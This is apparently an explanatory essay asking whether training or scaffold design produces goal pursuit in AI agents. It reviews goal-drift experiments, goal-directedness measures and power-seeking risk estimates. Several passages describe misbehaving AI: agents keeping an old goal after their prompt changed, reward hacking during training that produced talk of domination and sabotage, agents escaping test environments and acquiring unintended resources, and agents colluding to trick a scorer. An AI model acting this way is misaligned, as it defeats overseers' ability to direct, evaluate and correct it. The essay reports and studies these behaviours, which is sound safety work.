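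The Claude stream changed too. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and he let the model press more buttons in one step. By then he had also removed some help, including a second Claude that criticised the first. The LessWrong post credits the victory mainly to better vision, since Opus 4.7 could see the Victory Road switches without zooming.

Chance may also have helped. Earlier Claude models often used Dig to leave a cave when they were stuck, which reset the puzzles inside. Opus 4.7 had no creature that could learn Dig and threw away the item that teaches it. Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), warns viewers against treating the two streams as a serious competition because their harnesses differ so much. *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red* also stresses that results depend strongly on the scaffold.

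Walkthroughs for these games are common online, so it is hard to tell whether a model worked out a subgoal or remembered it. Opus 4.7 left Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, to fetch Flash, the move human players use to light it up. Its scaffold already marked the tiles it could walk on, so it gained nothing from the trip.

Anthropic has since claimed that Claude Fable 5 completed FireRed with vision alone. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* describes a blogger's attempt to repeat this with a setup inferred from clues. In the follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger reports that Fable 5 wrote down "Oak's Parcel", an early-game item, 141 turns before the game had shown it, and attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised guides. In FireRed, the guard does need Tea, so the memory that misled Gemini in Blue would have helped there.

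### Goal drift in controlled tests

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests agents for goal drift, the tendency to depart from an assigned goal over time, by varying one factor at a time. In its simulation, a language model manages an investment fund, and its system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each three-month step, the agent receives prices and news and can buy or sell shares. One group of shares serves the assigned goal and another serves a rival goal, such as profit. Emails and news stories argue for the rival goal but never instruct the agent to adopt it.

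The score compares a run under pressure with a run without it:

$$GD = \max(\phi_b - \phi_e,\ 0)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the fraction of the available budget that the agent puts into goal-aligned shares without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the fraction under pressure. If these are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 when the goal was profit, but all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding to the prompt that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

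In a harder version, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then to return to that goal. This tests, under controlled conditions, whether a subgoal outlasts its purpose. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no measurable amount of the wrong shares in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it was slightly worse at selling the old ones.

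To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless token, repeated to fill the same amount of context. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, which fits Gemini's habit of repeating old actions. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies gibberish also cannot use its trading tools, so it scores as drifting without pursuing a rival goal.

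Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test on newer models and measured drift from the current portfolio:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{rival}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where each $B$ is the money invested at step $t$. A portfolio split evenly between the two groups scores 0.5, and the score returns to zero if the agent corrects itself. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but all the newer models stayed close to zero for 30 steps.

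The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal.

| Model | After taking over a drifted run | After the goal in the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Followed the assigned goal | Switched |
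| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually identified the goal, followed it imperfectly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually identified the goal, followed it imperfectly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted to some extent | Kept to the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted | Kept to the old goal |

The last column suggests that editing an agent's prompt may not always redirect it. Editing works with JARVIS-1, whose scaffold writes a fresh prompt for each plan. An agent that carries a long record of its own actions may instead follow that record, which still reflects the old goal after the prompt has changed. However, the emails and news stories in the second phase also contained arguments for profit, so the history may not be the only reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal.

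Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table, and each test used only ten random starting points. Menon and colleagues also ran versions of their tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. How much a drifted history influenced the agent depended heavily on the environment, so we can't use the trading results to predict how often a model will stray from its goal in Pokémon.

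## Whether training or deployment design produces goal pursuit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept investing for profit after Menon and colleagues rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Whether it had acquired a goal of its own depends on what counts as having a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, some of which are quantitative.

### Treating a system as if it had a goal

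The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are entitled to treat a thing as having beliefs and desires whenever that helps us predict what it will do, regardless of its internal workings. He called this the intentional stance. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) points out that an agent may be unaware of the reasons an observer ascribes to it, for example when it learned a behaviour instead of planning it.

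The intentional stance works well on Voyager. An observer who assumes that Voyager wants a stone shovel and knows it has no planks will predict that it chops down a tree, without reading any code. But the prediction is about GPT-4, the prompts and the loop together, so it can't show which of them the goal belongs to. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in principle.

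Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that experiments can distinguish agents from other systems. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it walks toward 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Walking right therefore gets the cheese in 70% of attempts, and walking left in 30%. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time, a mouse that is after the cheese will start walking left once it has had a chance to learn about the ice, while a mouse that walks right out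 of habit will keep walking right.

By this test, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training ends, because their weights no longer change. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent and conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. VPT fits this description because, if Minecraft's recipes changed, it would keep using the old ones until somebody retrained it.

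Language models are harder to classify. Their weights don't change during play either, but they can be told in a prompt that the world has changed. GPT-4 Turbo did as well with ADAM's altered recipes as with the normal ones. ADAM's scaffold ran the experiments and the model drew conclusions from them, so the two passed the test together.

### A mouse with two choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

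$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $a_t$ is its action in situation $s_t$, and $n$ is the number of actions available. The utility function $U$ gives a score to each outcome and represents the suspected goal. The observer's prediction is $\pi_\beta$, which for a single choice is

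$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}}$$

The setting $\beta$ represents competence. At zero, the observer expects random actions, and at very high values the observer expects the best action every time. The formula uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the behaviour, so a system doesn't have to act perfectly to count as pursuing a goal.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Getting it is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best $\beta$ is about 0.69, which predicts exactly that 80%. A random guess would give each action 50%. The score is then

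$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes left scores 0, because the position of the cheese doesn't help predict its moves.

If the experimenters always put the cheese on the left, though, the mouse that always goes left would also score 0.69. Similarly, researchers could not tell whether robot arms that reached for a familiar bottle were pursuing it or repeating a learned movement until they moved the bottle. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour in the situations tested, and that a goal that predicts behaviour well there may not do so elsewhere.

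Agents also score low on easy goals. In a small grid world, the team widened the target area from one square to as many as four. A perfect player's score fell as the target widened, because reaching a wide target is weaker evidence that the agent aimed at it.

The choice of outcome matters most with language models. Any system with a fixed habit appears to pursue that habit perfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. For an agent that takes instructions, they recommend including the instruction in the suspected goal. JARVIS-1 would look only weakly directed at obtaining stone swords if researchers averaged over all of its roughly 200 tasks, but much more strongly directed at obtaining whatever item the prompt named.

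### Separating will from skill

A clumsy agent scores lower on MEG than a skilful one with the same aim. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take skill out of the measure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

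$R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of random actions, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly, as long as it fully uses the abilities it has.

$R_{\text{full}}$ is difficult to estimate. In one task, the model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by about 10%, so a careful builder averages several readings. The team first recorded the model's errors when it measured single blocks with no other task to do. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it estimates are tallest.

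Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 17.4 cm, and the model's average 16.8 cm. The model has gained 1.8 cm over random towers out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse tower because it didn't.

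No model was fully goal-directed on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They scored very high on a task that required them to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height, even though the software replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building to a given plan but did no better than the others when they also had to make the plan, so they scored lower.

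The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test where a tower collapsed at a set height and the model could rebuild it or give up. This test is better evidence of persistence than Claude's months in Pokémon, because here the model could stop.

The team also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in the prompt to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below its capability.

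Since the models had only a basic loop that reported the result of each action, most of the difference between them must come from their weights. This evidence is useful but narrow, because all the tests use blocks and all the models are now old. The team also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the game's responses, which made systematic testing difficult.

A low score also has more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops after one reading may have only a weak tendency to pursue the goal of building the tower, or its missing effort may be a sign of a trained goal to be brief.

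### The scaffold argument

With these definitions in hand, we can put the case for deployment design in premises:

1. A language model on its own returns text and stops, so it pursues nothing over time.
2. The same weights pursue a goal when a prompt states one and a loop keeps calling the model, and they pursue a different goal when the prompt changes.
3. If a system pursues a goal only when a certain part is present, and that part determines which goal, then its goal pursuit comes from that part.
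4. People write the prompt and the loop when they deploy a model, not when they train it.

So goal pursuit is a product of deployment design.

The evidence for the first two premises is good. VoyagerVision began building when its prompt changed, and GPT-4 made almost no progress in Minecraft with ReAct's loop but obtained iron tools with Voyager's.

Goal pursuit may need a particular deployment design, but that does not make the design its source, because goal pursuit also depends on the weights. A 3-billion-weight Llama model scored zero in Minecraft in every simple scaffold that Park and colleagues tried. Voyager would also pursue little with such a model, so the same reasoning would make the weights the source of its goal pursuit. The premise about which part determines the goal does favour the prompt, but it leaves open where the agent's capacity to pursue any goal comes from.

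### Predictors and characters

One version of the argument rests on how developers make a language model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text that people have already written. Training adjusts its weights to reduce

$$-\ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next token in the text. Whatever the model predicts, the next token stays what it was. Nothing in this stage rewards the model for steering events, because its predictions don't cause any. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness toward an outcome it cannot affect, so during pre-training the model should score zero toward anything beyond its own predictions. Inside a loop that plays Minecraft, the same weights could score well above zero.

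This is the basis of the simulator view, which Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* discusses. A pre-trained model that continues a story about a miner will write the miner's plans, and if a thief appears, it will write the thief's plans just as readily. The model needn't share the goals of any character it writes. On this view, a pure predictor is not a concern, but it becomes one when developers tune it with rewards based on people's ratings, because it may then simulate a single agent whose own goals are bad.

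Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, users of an AI product interact with that character.

Under the persona model, as in the scaffold argument, the network need not have goals of its own. But if training has settled on one character, that character appears under almost any prompt, along with whatever it tends to care about. Editing the prompt is then about as unlikely to remove the character's goals as it would be to remove goals in the weights.

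### Goals written in plain language

The most developed version of the argument for agents like Voyager is in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, which cites Voyager. A language agent keeps its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in files, and the surrounding program determines how the model uses each file. They compare this with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys it didn't need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent told to open chests would collect only as many keys as it could use, because the model understands what keys are for.

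They also consider the objection that a future model might have goals of its own and slip them into its plans, but they doubt that this would work. Nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights don't change during use, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where anyone could read them.

These points applied better to the agents of 2023 than to current ones. Faldor and colleagues gave their Minecraft agents standing instructions to check the result of each action and record lessons, so the model could hardly miss that it was acting. The Provider Adapter harness carries GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, so a long plan can persist outside a readable file. A goal written in English also depends on how the model interprets it. Gemini 2.5 Pro always had the goal of finishing Pokémon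 Blue, but for hours it pursued that goal by looking for an item that wasn't in the game.

In the forum discussion of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay, a reader worried that an architecture that spells everything out may be too slow to compete, and that an attacker could target the underlying model. Malicious skill files, described earlier, are one way to attack the model.

### What training contributes

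Critics of the scaffold argument can grant that people write the goal but argue that training produces the readiness to pursue it. A model that has only learned to predict text might continue "get a diamond pickaxe" with another line of a forum post. Instruction tuning makes it treat the sentence as a task. Everitt and colleagues' results support this view, since models in the same basic loop put in different amounts of effort, and their ranking by effort stayed much the same from task to task.

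A defender can answer that readiness to pursue any goal is not itself a goal, just as a translator's readiness to translate both cookbooks and divorce papers doesn't imply an interest in either. This seems right about the content of goals. But a trained readiness also includes how hard the model tries and what it does when the direct approach fails, and deployers don't change these by changing the goal in the prompt.

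Reinforcement learning on long tasks strengthens the critics' case, because it rewards a model for the consequences of its actions. VPT's steep discounting, however, gave it almost no reason to learn to replace a broken pickaxe. With a discount factor of 0.99999 per step, a reward three minutes away would keep 96% of its value instead of 3%, which would give the model a reason to learn the replacement. Training might still fail, since it is hard to work out which of several thousand actions earned a late reward. If it succeeded, the network itself would have learned some of the persistence that JARVIS-1 got from a programmer's loop.

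This habit shows only when the model runs in a loop, but the training also takes place in a loop. SIMA 2 learned by acting in games and receiving scores for whole attempts, and OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. When developers train a model in the kind of scaffold they later deploy it in, there is no clear answer to whether training or deployment design produces the goal pursuit. A better question is how much of it remains when the model is moved to a different scaffold.

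A model can also learn in training to do what a scaffold once did for it. OpenAI's o1 learned to write out its reasoning, and the Gemini agents that defeated the Ender Dragon seem to have learned to choose their next task. In 2023, researchers could remove the part of Voyager's scaffold that chose its next task, but removing that function from the Gemini agents would probably require changing the network itself.

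Still, these are abilities to plan, and people chose the top-level goal, the dragon. A model can become very good at working out what a goal requires without acquiring a goal of its own. Moving planning into the weights therefore weakens the claim that scaffolds produce goal pursuit much more than the claim that prompts supply the goals. Only evidence of agents pursuing something that nobody asked for would weaken the second claim.

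### Ends the prompt did not state

π0.5's habit of reaching for objects without an instruction came from its training demonstrations, though it is a very modest goal. The old investment goal that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing came from an earlier prompt, not training, but their readiness to follow their own past behavior over a new instruction may come from training.

Narrow training has produced more worrying results. Envisioning's *Persona selection model* summarises an effect called emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to the reading notes in persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also produced signs of a wish for world domination and an inclination to sabotage, though no prompt named these aims.

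Under the persona model, this happens because the training implies a certain kind of character. Someone who cheats at work is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the language model shifts toward a character with the whole set of traits. If so, reinforcement learning could change a model's goals without anyone rewarding the new goals. But researchers deliberately set up the training in these cases, and a model that expresses a desire for domination in a short test may not pursue it through a long task. Envisioning notes that Marks and colleagues leave open whether their account will hold as developers do more training after the prediction stage.

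Reports from actual use bear more directly on the question, though they are harder to interpret. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, rates incidents partly by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Examples include breaking out of a closed test environment and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have. Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to the investigation, OpenAI agents under test worked together for days in July 2026 to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats.

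An agent that overreaches may be pursuing the stated goal but ignoring limits the user took for granted, for example by editing the saved game when told to get a diamond. It may instead be pursuing a goal of its own, such as a passing score, which reinforcement learning with automatic scorers could well instil. These two cases look the same whenever the user also asked for a passing score.

Researchers could test whether an agent pursues the score or the real task by telling it that the scorer is broken and that only the task matters, then seeing which one it works on. An agent that still tries to raise its score has a goal its prompt did not state.

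Researchers have rarely had controls of this kind when incidents came to light. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), written before the July incident, calls the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such cases and to investigate what "motives" lay behind the worst ones and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives. It is fairly clear that agents sometimes do things their users would have forbidden, but much less clear that they have lasting aims of their own.

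### Whether power-seeking is the default

The argument that AI systems will seek power by default assumes that training produces systems that pursue goals, and that power helps achieve those goals. The dispute about scaffolds bears on both assumptions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's probability estimates for the steps by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to catastrophe through loss of human control. They take AGI to mean an agent that can carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They then revise the estimates in two ways to allow for language agents, one modest and one stronger. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

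| Step | Carlsmith | Modest revision | Stronger revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build than AGI that doesn't | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

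The result depends almost entirely on how far they cut the first and third estimates, and they present the cuts as illustrations. They cut the first because a goal is easy to state in English, and the third because an agent's plans are easy to read. Training that gave the model goals of its own would undermine both reasons, because the written goal would no longer be its only goal, and its written plan might omit the others.

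If the scaffold argument were completely right, training would not make systems seek power. An agent might still do so, because a capable planner with an ambitious enough instruction and an endless loop could work out that money and access would help. Whether agents sought power by default would then depend on what people asked for. Bounded goals and limits on attempts, such as Voyager's four rounds, would be effective remedies, but people would also have reason to worry about whoever writes the prompt. The philosopher Yum argues that aligned systems are easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, who shares many of Yum's concerns, replies that the case for language agents concerned only the risk of losing control of AI.

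An intermediate position seems the best supported. People supply the goal, and training determines how readily and how far the model pursues it. Everitt and colleagues point out that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for using unsafe means toward a longer-term goal. A model that puts little effort into a simple task is unlikely to seek extra resources to complete it. Weak goal pursuit therefore makes models safer in one respect, but developers have strong commercial reasons to train it out. On this view, training doesn't produce power-seeking by default, but power-seeking becomes more likely as training rewards success on long tasks without penalizing unsafe means.

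If training also instils goals that nobody stated, this establishes the first premise of the argument that agents will seek power. The argument also requires those goals to be large and lasting. A robot arm that aims only to pick things up has no use for power, and an agent trying to pass its current test has a use for passwords only until the test is over. An agent would have reason to gain and keep power if its goals extended beyond the task, but the evidence is weakest for goals of that kind.

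Training could also make an agent seek power for its own sake, as it made the chest-opening agent seek keys. If extra access helped with most training tasks, training may have favoured getting access as an end in itself. This is hard to detect. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent can influence its target only through some intermediate thing, it looks at least as directed toward the intermediate thing as toward the target. So an agent that needs access for every task will look as if it wants access, whether or not it does.

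Kenton and colleagues' test suggests checking whether an agent still pursues an intermediate goal after the world is changed so that reaching it no longer helps. Researchers could give an agent a task it can finish with its current permissions, tell it so, and leave open an easy route to further permissions. An agent that treats access as a means to finishing the task would ignore the route.
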